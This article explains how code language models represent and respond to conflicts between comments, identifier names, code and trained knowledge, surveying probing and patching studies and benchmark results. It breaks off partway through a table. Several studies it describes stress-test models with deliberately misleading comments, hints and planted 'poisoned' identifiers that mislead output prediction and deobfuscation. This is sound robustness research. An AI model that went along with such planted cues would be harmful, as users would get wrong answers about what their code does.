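# Where code language models represent conflicting information in a prompt

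## What is conflicting information in a code prompt, and what can be read inside the model?

A code language model is a neural network that takes a piece of program text, the prompt, and predicts what text comes next. The prompt usually contains two kinds of information about what a program does. The implementation is the executable code, which determines the program's behaviour. Cues are comments, function names, variable names and similar parts that suggest what the code does but don't affect the result when it runs. The two agree in well-kept software, but they can conflict when a programmer changes a function without updating its comment, or chooses a name that describes only part of what the function does. The model then has to answer from conflicting information. Interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, tries to find where the model represents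 this conflict and how the conflict affects its answer.

A small function serves as an illustration:

```python
# Return True if n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, so the function returns `True` for even numbers, and comment and code agree that `compute(4)` is `True`. Now change one word:

```python
# Return True if n is odd
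def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

Python ignores comments, so `compute(4)` still returns `True`, the execution-consistent answer. Someone who read only the comment would expect `False`, the cue-consistent answer.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) built 45 sets of short Python functions for *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. Each set has an aligned version, one with an altered cue, and one with altered code. In the even/odd case, the code edit changes `0` to `1` but leaves the comment as it was, so `compute(4)` returns `False` while the comment still suggests `True`. Every edit keeps the number of tokens the same, so researchers can compare the two versions position by position. A model's answer can match the cue, the result of running the code, both or neither.

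Whether a cue-consistent answer is a mistake depends on the task. The code determines what `compute(4)` returns. But when someone asks for a unit test, the comment may describe what the programmer wanted and the code may contain the bug, and nothing in the prompt shows which is correct.

### Four kinds of conflict

A conflict between cue and implementation fits into two lines:

```python
# Return the larger of a and b
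def pick(a, b): return min(a, b)
```

Here `pick(3, 8)` returns 3, but the comment suggests 8. For `pick(5, 5)`, the code and the comment both give 5, so a test with that input cannot show which one the model followed.

A prompt can also contain competing values for one variable:

```python
x = 3
x = 7
```

This program is valid, and `x` is 7 because the later assignment wins in Python. The prompt contains two candidate answers, and the model has to apply this rule to choose between them. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model on a harder, related problem. Their programs have 17 lines, and the answer is at the end of a chain such as `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, which can be up to four steps long and appears among other, irrelevant chains.

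Names can mislead about a type, that is, about what sort of value a variable holds:

```python
def first_half(n):
    return n[:len(n) // 2]
```

Programmers tend to call integers `n`, but if a function takes the length of `n` and slices it, `n` must be a sequence such as a string or a list. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, call misleading features like this name distractors. In one example, StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with about a billion parameters, correctly predicted the type `dict` for an argument named `config`. When they renamed the argument to `__tmp0` throughout, which does not change the program's behaviour, the model predicted `Repository`, an invented type. This edit removes a helpful name rather than adding a misleading one, so it is stronger evidence that the model depends on names than that it handles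 contradictions badly.

The last kind sets the prompt against parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training and answers without help from the prompt:

```python
# scipy.histogram no longer exists; use numpy.histogram
counts, edges =
```

A model whose training data predates the change may have learned the old call. This is a context-memory conflict. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real library changes, including this one. The clearer cases of conflict are the 45 removed or deprecated functions and the 128 modified ones. The other 97 changes introduce new functions, for which an older model has learned no earlier usage that could conflict with the prompt.

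In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) give a model the query alone and treat its answer as its parametric knowledge. They define a conflict as any added context incompatible with that answer. Whether a prompt contains a conflict therefore depends on the model, because the same note can contradict an older model's answer and agree with a newer one's. The added context can be true or false. The notes in Ashik and colleagues' benchmark describe real updates, while Bae and colleagues invent theirs, declaring functions or operators in the model's own solution deprecated.

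When a comment contradicts its code, two assignments disagree, or a name doesn't fit the operations on it, both sides of the conflict are in the prompt, and a researcher can edit either one. In a context-memory conflict, only one side is in the prompt, and the other is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) makes a similar distinction for natural language, using an established division into three types: context-memory conflict (a prompt that begins "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for Poland's capital), conflict between different pieces of context, and conflict within memory, where rewording a question changes the model's answer. Disagreements inside a code prompt are closest to conflict between pieces of context. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since `n` suggests an integer only because the model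 learned from code in which it usually is one. For locating a conflict, though, the important question is whether the rival answer has a position in the prompt that a researcher can examine.

### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, like most current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in this order. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as `odd`, `%` and `0`. Each token has a numbered position. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at that position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Wu and colleagues' small model, the vector has 512 entries and passes through 12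 layers. Of the four models that Abdelsalam and colleagues study, Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and the others have 32.

Each layer has two components, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. At a given position, each of several attention heads assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, computes a weighted sum of the information there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information therefore flows only from left to right. The feed-forward block then transforms what the stream holds at each position separately, including whatever attention has just added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts learned in training, which makes them one plausible place for the memory side of a context-memory conflict to enter the stream.

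For one position, the step from layer *l* to the next is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

where h(l) is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at that layer and position. The attention term depends on the hidden states at this position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward term depends on h(l) + attention at this position alone. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.) Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the final state equals the starting vector plus every update along the way. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it.

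After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position, called the readout position, by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit for `True` is 2 higher than the logit for `False`, `True` is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

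Ferrando and colleagues point out that the multiplication is linear, so the logits are a sum with one term for each attention head and feed-forward block, plus one for the starting vector. In the "odd" version of `compute`, some terms may raise the logit for `False` and others the logit for `True`. The prediction depends on the total, so the model need not resolve the conflict in any single place.

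### Two coordinates: layer and position

A transformer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so specifying a location inside it means choosing both a layer and a token. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compare two common places to look for a signal of whether a program is correct: the state at the last token, and the average over all tokens of the model's response. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the better choice differed between the two sets of programming problems.

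Suppose the "odd" version of the prompt ends with the line `assert compute(4) ==`, so that the next token is the answer. At 40 tokens, a 28-layer model would produce 1,120 hidden states after the starting vectors. Three columns of that grid matter most, and the left-to-right rule limits what each can contain:

| Layer | At `odd` in the comment | At `0` in the body | At the final `==` |
|---|---|---|---|
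| 28 (last) | comment up to `odd` | comment, and body up to `0` | whole prompt; the logits come from here |
| 1 to 27 | comment up to `odd` | comment, and body up to `0` | whole prompt |
| 0 (starting vector) | the token `odd` only | the token `0` only | the token `==` only |

The states in the `odd` column are the same whatever function body follows, so they can represent the comment's meaning but cannot represent the conflict at any depth. The states through `return n % 2 ==` cannot represent it either, because the line could still end in `0` or `1`. The `0` is the first position where a state could combine the comment's meaning with the code that contradicts it.

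Information needs at least one layer for each move between token positions, so it can go from `odd` to the final token in one move, or through `0` in two. Abdelsalam and colleagues mapped a grid of this kind for Qwen2.5 7B using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Copying the state at `odd` shifted the answer in early layers, copying it at `0` did so in a later band of layers, and copying it at the last token did so in the final layers.

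In `def first_half(n):`, a type annotation would go right after `n`, before the slicing that reveals the type. A model working strictly left to right could use only the function and parameter names to predict it. Lucchetti and Guha therefore use models that can fill a gap in the middle of a text. The prompt presents the code before the gap, then the code after it, and finally the position from which the model predicts the type.

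### Present, used and decisive

Finding a state that reflects the word "odd" does not explain the model's answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a state merely represents from information that later computation uses. For conflicts, it helps to also ask whether the information decides the output.

The comment's wording is present in the hidden state at `0`, halfway through the layers, if it can be recovered from that state, for instance with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. The model uses that information if changing it in the state changes the model's later computation. The information is decisive if changing it changes which token has the highest logit. Suppose `True` leads `False` by 3 logits when the comment contains "even". If putting the "odd"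 information into the state cuts the lead to 1, the model uses the comment but still answers `True`. If the lead falls to −1, the answer becomes `False`, so the information is decisive.

A probe may read information best at one layer even though changing that information affects the output only many layers later. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how one natural-language model infers its conversation partner's expertise. A probe could read the expertise best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the output, and effects began only near layer 36. The study used only 28 base conversations, so its layer numbers should not be expected to hold for code models.

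A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a state has no effect on a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the states at the objects, but copying those states between images could change the model's count. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states had no effect.

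*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between the information present in a model's state and the information the model uses. Available information is the mutual information between the true answer and the state at the readout position, or how many bits the state provides about the answer. Used information is the mutual information between the true answer and the model's choice. Dividing used information by available information gives a ratio between 0 and 1. If two answers are equally likely and the state fully determines which one is correct, 1 bit is available. A model that picks correctly 75% of the time, with the same error rate for each answer, uses about 0.19 bits.

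The measure can be misleading on conflicting prompts. If every comment in a test set contradicts its code and there are only two possible answers, a model that always follows the comment is always wrong but still scores a full bit, because the correct answer is always the one it didn't choose. Mixing in an equal number of aligned prompts fixes this, because the comment then gives no information about the correct answer.

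A successful intervention does not settle what a state contributes, a gap Hu and colleagues describe as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose that copying a mid-layer state at the final `==` from the "odd" run into the "even" run flips the answer for `compute(4)` from `True` to `False`. The state might hold the finished answer `False` or the information that the function tests for oddness. Copying it into an "even" prompt that asks about `compute(5)` would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a finished `False` would leave the answer at `False`, while information about oddness would push it towards `True`.

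## How do models behave when names, comments and code disagree?

Searching for conflicts inside a model only makes sense if they change what the model does. The clearest test is output prediction, in which a model reads a function and an input and predicts the return value. In this test, an answer that fits the name or comment but differs from the real result is always a mistake.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, took 1,279 such questions from two benchmarks. CRUXEval has 800 short synthetic functions, all named `f`. LiveCodeBench has 479 questions about solutions that people wrote for programming puzzles. The researchers stripped out every comment to get a clean baseline, then edited the code in ways that leave its return value unchanged. Three of the edits insert false English. On the even-number function from the previous section, they might look like this:

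```python
def compute(n):
    # The parameter n is never used
    print("This function returns an empty list")
    return n % 2 == 0  # Hint: compute(4) gives False
```

The experiment used misleading comments, misleading print statements and misleading hints separately. The comments and print statements are generic and plainly wrong, while the hints are plausible and point to a wrong answer. Averaged over 17 models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

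| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholder names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout form | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Misleading hints | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Roundabout conditions make the code harder to follow but lower scores only slightly, whereas false statements in English lower them a lot, whether they appear in comments or in print statements. The size of the drop varied widely between models. With misleading comments, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 43.3% to 18.2% on CRUXEval, while Llama 3.1 405B lost only 4.2 points. The Qwen2.5-7B result is relevant here because Abdelsalam and colleagues mapped the internals of a model of the same family and size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resistance to one kind of cue did not carry over to another, as it lost 7.1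 points to misleading comments on LiveCodeBench but 32.1 to hints.

The baseline contains no comments, so these drops reflect both the false content and the extra text. Adding irrelevant code, which contains no false statement about the function, still lowers CRUXEval scores by 8 points. Abdelsalam and colleagues avoid this problem by using one-word edits, so their aligned and conflicting versions have comments of the same length.

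A model can also rely on a misleading cue without losing accuracy. When Lam and colleagues instead asked models for an input that produces a given output, misleading comments slightly raised the average accuracy of direct answers. Many inputs can be correct, and the false comments made models more likely to skip parts of the code in ways that still led to a valid input.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

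Direct answers are the behaviour most comparable to studies of model internals that examine a single next-token prediction. In Lam and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step before it answers, reduced the average accuracy lost to misleading hints from 20% of baseline to 6%, and the loss from misleading comments from 24% to 15%. The loss from print statements fell only from 24% to 20%, because models tended to copy the printed messages into their reasoning.

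Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning by default, did better on most edits but not all. On LiveCodeBench, misleading hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by only 0.6 points, though its average reasoning grew from 906 to 2,597 tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high effort, also reasoned about three times as long and still lost 28.4 points from a perfect baseline. QwQ-32B lost about one point, but it produced more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 questions. In the failure that the researchers traced, it worked out the correct output early, returned to the hint repeatedly, and ended by writing "Hmm" over 12,000 times. A conflict can therefore affect a model's computation even when the final answer is correct.

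The effect is small in some newer models. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of edit to problems from two programming websites. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 lost no accuracy to misleading comments and 0.5% of its baseline accuracy to hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 1.9% on any edit. o4-mini and Qwen3-235B also reasoned before answering, but they lost 13.6% and 27.6% to misleading comments. Among models that answered directly, the loss from comments ranged from 7.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39.8% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model.

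None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026. For those models, the effect on accuracy is probably close to zero when they reason first about short functions, since it was already that small for GPT-5. We can't infer the same for direct answers or harder programs. GPT-5 scored 99.5% on the unedited problems, so the test may be too easy to reveal a remaining weakness.

### Lost cues, false cues and unfamiliar code

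When renaming variables lowers accuracy, there are at least three possible reasons. The old names may have helped, the new names may suggest something false, or the new code may look unlike anything in the training data. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used four kinds of renaming that help to tell these apart. They replaced names with placeholders such as `var1`, with look-alike strings of nearly identical characters, with terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or with misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that computes a sum. The models reasoned step by step and predicted the output of 96 complex LiveCodeBench solutions. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

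| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Look-alike names hurt all four models' performance the most, even though they aren't misleading. This may be partly because the names are unfamiliar and partly because the variables are hard to tell apart. Misleading names did much less harm here, perhaps because they are ordinary and readable. But on 37 longer programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, misleading names hurt Qwen3-Coder the most.

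Placeholder names lower performance even though a program runs the same way whatever its variables are called. Memorisation accounts for part of the drop. Le and colleagues gave the functions new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the published benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 samples with the original names, compared with 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The familiar names seem to have triggered recall of a stored answer. The counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on LiveCodeBench, so recall can't explain every drop.

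Losing informative names matters more in summarisation, because the names often describe what the code is for. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when the class had its original names. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line. On ClassEval, its average score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o judging its own summaries. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names there have a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval, so removing them took away less information.

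Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that false names actively mislead models. Their renaming method, Face/Off, gives each function the names from an unrelated donor function. They applied it to functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented open-source code, and asked models to choose whether the function's own description or the donor's matched the code. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, but only 76.1% of the time with donor names. Since placeholders did not lower its accuracy, the loss of helpful names cannot explain the fall. GPT-3.5-turbo was affected by both missing and false names. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% with the original names to 81.4% with placeholders and 52.4%, about chance, with donor names.

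Code completion gave a similar result. Placeholders raised the share of problems DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved from 86.2% to 89.4%, while donor names lowered it to 57.5%. In one case, a half-written function for computing the mean absolute deviation of a list had the donor name `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo finished it by counting even and odd numbers.

Shen and colleagues also tested a case where names should not matter. They chose 317 variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as an assignment, and renamed only that one variable each time. Across three models, accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Misleading names therefore seem to reduce accuracy less when nearby code determines the type. The comparison with the other tasks is imperfect, because they renamed many identifiers at once, while this one renamed a single variable,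 usually of a simple type. Individual predictions can still flip, as in the `config` example from Lucchetti and Guha.

When a study compares a model's internal activity on original code and on code with placeholder names, a layer where the two diverge may only be where the model uses a helpful name. Finding where the model represents a conflict requires comparing a false cue with a true cue that looks equally ordinary.

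### Can following the cue be reasonable?

Names and comments are usually right, so it is reasonable for a model trained on real code to use them. Shen and colleagues make this point and cite research in which misleading landmarks in code also gave human programmers false first impressions. When the intent is unknown, as in the earlier unit-test example, the comment, rather than the code, may be correct.

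Uncertainty about what the user wants is a weak explanation for errors in output prediction, where the question is what the code does. Lam and colleagues added an instruction to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. GPT-4o's direct answers on LiveCodeBench barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9% correct, compared with 64.5% when there were no misleading comments. The instruction helped more when models reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3 went from 70.2% to 82.1%, still about 10 points below its score on clean code.

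Evidence from a stronger model is more ambiguous. Obfuscation makes a program hard to read, often by storing its names in encoded form. Deobfuscation is the attempt to restore readable code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) planted wrong names in a JavaScript physics simulation before obfuscating it, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected such names when the code was readable. When it deobfuscated the code, it used `attraction` in all eight baseline runs. In 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, the model still described the operation correctly in a comment or in the surrounding text, sometimes right beside the wrong name.

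The model kept the wrong name `attraction` in all nine runs where the prompt asked it to verify the names or warned that they might be adversarial. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, the model kept the name in only one of five runs. The pattern was the same for a second program, a pathfinding algorithm, where no wrong names remained after a fresh implementation.

The model may have been following the task correctly, since deobfuscation means recovering the original source and the decoded names are the best available evidence of what that source contained. The success of the fresh-implementation prompt fits this reading, because new code has no need to preserve the old names. The nine verification runs fit it less well, since one of the prompts explicitly asked for names that match the mathematics. The model kept even an absurd name such as `combustion` in five out of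 five runs. However, when every planted name came from engineering, it corrected them all, which suggests that it responds to the whole set of names and not just to each one separately.

The study covers two programs, and its single author knew which names were wrong when scoring the accompanying descriptions. It doesn't provide a failure rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in ordinary use, but it shows that a strong model can produce a correct description and a wrong name in the same response. A wrong name in the output is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the right information.

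### When the rival answer comes from training

In Ashik and colleagues' library-update benchmark, the information in the prompt is correct and what the model learned in training is out of date. They tested GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. They gave each model a short description of a library change, with or without the full documentation, and asked for example code.

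With the description alone, 74.6% of the outputs included an attempt to use the updated function. Adding the documentation raised this to 92.9%. Of the outputs that included an attempt, 42.6% ran successfully with the description alone and 66.4% with the documentation. Outputs for modified functions failed most often, with only 58.2% running successfully even with documentation. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function, such as a new parameter, conflicts more with what the model has learned than an entirely new function does.

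Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 66.4% figure by only about 1.5 points. Adding an instruction to check the finished code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary raised it to about 74%. The share of outputs that attempted the update rose only slightly, to about 95%, so checking mostly repaired code that already followed the new documentation.

When a model fails to follow updated documentation, the cause is not always its memory of the old version. With the best prompt, 195 outputs still ignored the update. A GPT-5 mini judge found that 16.4% of these used only the old function and 42.1% lacked the required change. Some outputs in the second group may also reflect memory, since leaving out a new parameter looks the same as calling the function the old way, but others may result from misreading the prompt.

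When models complete buggy code, the description is right and the code is wrong, which is the reverse of the usual conflict. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) flipped one operator in half-finished functions, for example from `+=` to `-=`, and kept the description of what the function should do. CodeGen-2B, a small model of that period, solved 54.9% of the problems from the correct beginnings but only 3.1% from the altered ones, which was worse than the 9.3% it solved with no partial code. It usually continued as if the operator were still correct. In the misleading-comment experiments, by contrast, models react too strongly to the comment.

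Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied a different problem, which is whether models reproduce known bugs when completing code. They cut off 546 Java programs just before a line that had once contained a bug and asked seven models for the next line. On average, a model produced 151 lines that matched or resembled the corrected version and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. Of GPT-4o's 184 buggy lines, 152 were identical to the historical bug, which suggests memorisation. Because the bug was never in the prompt, the prompt has no token position where a researcher could look for it.

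## What can a linear probe show about a conflict at each layer?

Misleading comments and names change models' answers, so the hidden states must contain some information about them. The simplest tool for finding this information is a linear probe, which researchers train on the hidden states at one layer and one token position. The probe learns to predict a property of the prompt, such as whether the comment contains the word "odd" or whether the comment and the code disagree.

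### Training one probe per layer

For functions like `compute`, with its comment about even or odd numbers, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write several hundred prompts and label each one, for example 1 if comment and code disagree and 0 if they agree.
2. Choose a token position, such as the final `==` in `assert compute(4) ==`.
3. Run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state at that position after each layer.
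4. For each layer, fit a classifier to the saved states from about 80% of the prompts.
5. Test the classifier on the remaining prompts.
6. Plot test accuracy against layer number.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, y is the label, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. When w·h + b is 0, the probability is 0.5, and when it is 2, the probability is 0.88. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that these probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible.

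The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures only how far a state lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the property from other information in the state, whereas a linear one succeeds mainly when the model has already put the property into an easily readable form.

Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen prompt with label 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen one with label 0. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold used to separate the two labels.

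### The position and the label decide what the probe tests

The same model and the same prompts can give very different curves, depending on what the researcher labels and where the probe reads:

| Label | Position | What high accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Comment contains "odd" | The token `odd` or `even` | Very little, because the token itself differs |
| Comment contains "odd" | Final `==` | The comment's wording has reached the readout position |
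| Comment and code disagree | Final `==` | The state reflects a comparison of the two, if the prompts are balanced |
| Model answers `False` | Final `==` | The state predicts the output, for whatever reason |

A label can also mark whether a piece of text is a comment at all, regardless of whether it is true.

Without the balance condition in the third row, a probe could score well without detecting a conflict. If every conflicting prompt has an "odd" comment above code that tests for even numbers, and every aligned prompt has an "even" comment above the same code, the probe can separate them by detecting the word "odd". To prevent this, the prompts must include all four combinations of comment and code in equal numbers.

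A linear probe can't detect every conflict from the two separate facts when the prompts include all four combinations. Suppose the state records the comment as c (+1 for odd, −1 for even) and the code as k in the same way, each along its own direction. The probe's total is then pc + qk + b for some weights p and q. The totals for the two conflicting combinations, p − q + b and −p + q + b, add up to 2b. So do the totals for the two aligned combinations, p + q + b and −p − q + b. A perfect probe needs positive totals for both conflicts and negative totals for both aligned cases, so b would have to be both positive and negative. High accuracy on balanced prompts would therefore mean that the model has combined the two facts into a new feature.

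The token position a probe reads matters as much as the layer. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, studied this in natural language with LLaMA 2 models. For each of 50 well-known facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. The model read one passage and then a question, such as "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" The question was the same for every passage about a fact, so any difference between the hidden states at its tokens had to come from the passage.

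In the lower layers, the probes recovered more about the passage from tokens that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", than from other tokens. In the upper layers, the other tokens became equally informative and then more so. A researcher who probed only the last token would conclude that the information appears later than it does. If the labels only distinguish "film director" passages from "graphic designer" passages, a successful probe shows that the layer encodes the passage's content, but not that the model has detected a contradiction with its memory.

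Ju and colleagues measured usable information, in bits, because accuracy can reach its maximum before usable information does. With two equally common labels, a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and one that always gives it 0.99 are both 100% accurate, but the first extracts only 0.26 bits and the second extracts 0.99.

### Names that contradict types

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. The researcher trains an identical probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, is low if the probe does nearly as well on the random labels.

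*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) used this measure in the most direct probing test of misleading names. The model must fill in a missing function name in Java and Python programs, where only the type of the argument shows which of two functions fits. Gorgone and Carcassi trained probes at the position where the model makes that prediction to identify which of eight types the argument had: strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers, or lists of each. The training programs had random names. In the misleading test programs, every variable's name contained a wrong type, so an integer might be named `var_str`.

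Chance is 12.5%, so the highest possible selectivity is 87.5. These results are for probes trained and tested on the same kind of code:

| Model | Code | Layer | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B (32 layers) | Python without type annotations | 16 | 84 | 61 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Python with type annotations | 16 | 86 | 64 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Java | 16 | 87 | 74 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B (24 layers) | Python without type annotations | 11 | 85 | 76 |
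| SantaCoder 1.1B | Python with type annotations | 11 | 86 | 70 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | Java | 13 | 87 | 71 |

A linear probe can still read the true type of most variables, even when the name contradicts it and no annotation states it. But misleading names make the type harder to read, including in Java, where the code declares each type. This effect is larger in the late layers than in the middle ones.

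The drop doesn't show that the type in the name replaced the true type. Gorgone and Carcassi drew the wrong types evenly from the alternatives, so a probe that read only the name would spread its errors evenly, but in CodeLlama the misleading names mainly led the probe to mistake floating-point numbers for integers. A second probe, trained to predict the type in the name, would test directly whether both types are present in the same state. The comparison also lacks programs whose names match the types, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar naming pattern rather than the false information.

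The argument's type was also much easier to decode than the function choice it was supposed to determine. In Python without annotations, CodeLlama's selectivity for which function belongs in the gap was only 12 out of a possible 50, and misleading names lowered it to 4. Even an answer that a probe can decode might not affect the output, because *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that an external probe's success doesn't show that the model's remaining layers can decode the same state.

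### Deprecation notes

Bae and colleagues trained probes on context-memory conflicts in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. After a model solved a Python problem, they gave it the problem again with an invented note about a function or operator it had used. According to the note, the function or operator had either been deprecated and removed or been replaced by an identical function, such as `new_sorted` for `sorted`.

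A response counted as parametric if it still used the old function or operator. After a deprecation note, it counted as following the note if the old item was absent. After a replacement note, it also had to use the new function. The table gives the percentage of parametric responses, followed by the percentage that followed the note:

| Note | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated | 94.9 / 5.1 | 84.4 / 15.6 | 82.6 / 17.4 |
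| Function replaced | 83.3 / 1.9 | 75.8 / 9.4 | 52.2 / 25.7 |
| Operator deprecated | 94.7 / 5.3 | 91.9 / 8.1 | 89.4 / 10.6 |

The remaining responses to replacement notes used both functions or neither. All three models mostly ignored the notes, though the larger ones followed them more often. The trend was the opposite for world capitals. When the prompt stated a false capital, the 1B model repeated it 47.7% of the time and the 8B model 0.5% of the time.

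The probes read the residual stream at the first generated token. For probes trained and tested on code, accuracy rose steeply with depth. In the 8B model, it was 62.5% at layer 0, 85.2% at layer 1 and 96.1% at layer 3, and stayed at 100% from layer 12 onwards. Accuracy reached 100% at layer 4 in the 3B model and at layer 6 in the 1B model. On questions about capitals and Olympic medals, it rose more gradually, from about 67% to 97–99% in the last layers.

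The meaning of these figures depends on the labels, which the paper defines inconsistently. In the main text, the label is whether the model's response relied on its parametric knowledge or on the conflicting note. The appendix, however, lists 468 code statements, 234 "conflict" and 234 "true". Responses to the notes were mostly parametric, in proportions that differed between models, so labels based on responses would not naturally split evenly. The probes probably learned to distinguish prompts with a conflicting statement from prompts without one.

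If so, the probes could succeed without detecting any conflict. Every note in the published templates contains the word "deprecated", and most of the sentence around it is fixed. If the "true" prompts lack that wording, a probe only needs to detect the deprecation sentence. The perfect accuracy at layer 4 of the 3B model fits this explanation well, since attention can carry information about a distinctive word to later tokens in a single layer. To recognise a real conflict, the model would have to relate the note to the solution it was about to write. A better comparison would use the same sentence about a function that the model's solution doesn't need. Bae and colleagues list better control of confounding factors in the dataset as future work.

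Probes trained on the factual questions were also tested on code, to see whether they had learned something general. At most layers accuracy was close to 50%, and often exactly 50.00% with no variation between random seeds. A probe gets exactly that score if it gives every prompt the same label and the two labels are equally common. Its dividing line may have been in the wrong place for code, so the score doesn't rule out a direction shared by the factual questions and code.

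The exception was a group of layers in the 8B model. Accuracy was 56.5% at layer 18, 63.1% at layer 19, 80.65% at layer 20 and 72.7% at layer 21, then 50.00% again at layer 22. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models begin to represent conflict in general. The evidence for that is thin, because the 80.65% is the best of 76 results across the layers of three models, and a non-linear probe at the same layer scored 50.04%. At layer 23 of the 3B model, accuracy was 28.4%, well below chance, and reversing the probe's answers would have given about 72%. Evidently, a direction that separates the two classes can point the opposite way in a new domain.

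The researchers then used the probes for steering. They took the average difference between hidden states on conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept only the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the state at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The success rate is the percentage of responses that switched to the intended source, among those that had not already used it:

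| Probe trained on → steering tested on | Intended source | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
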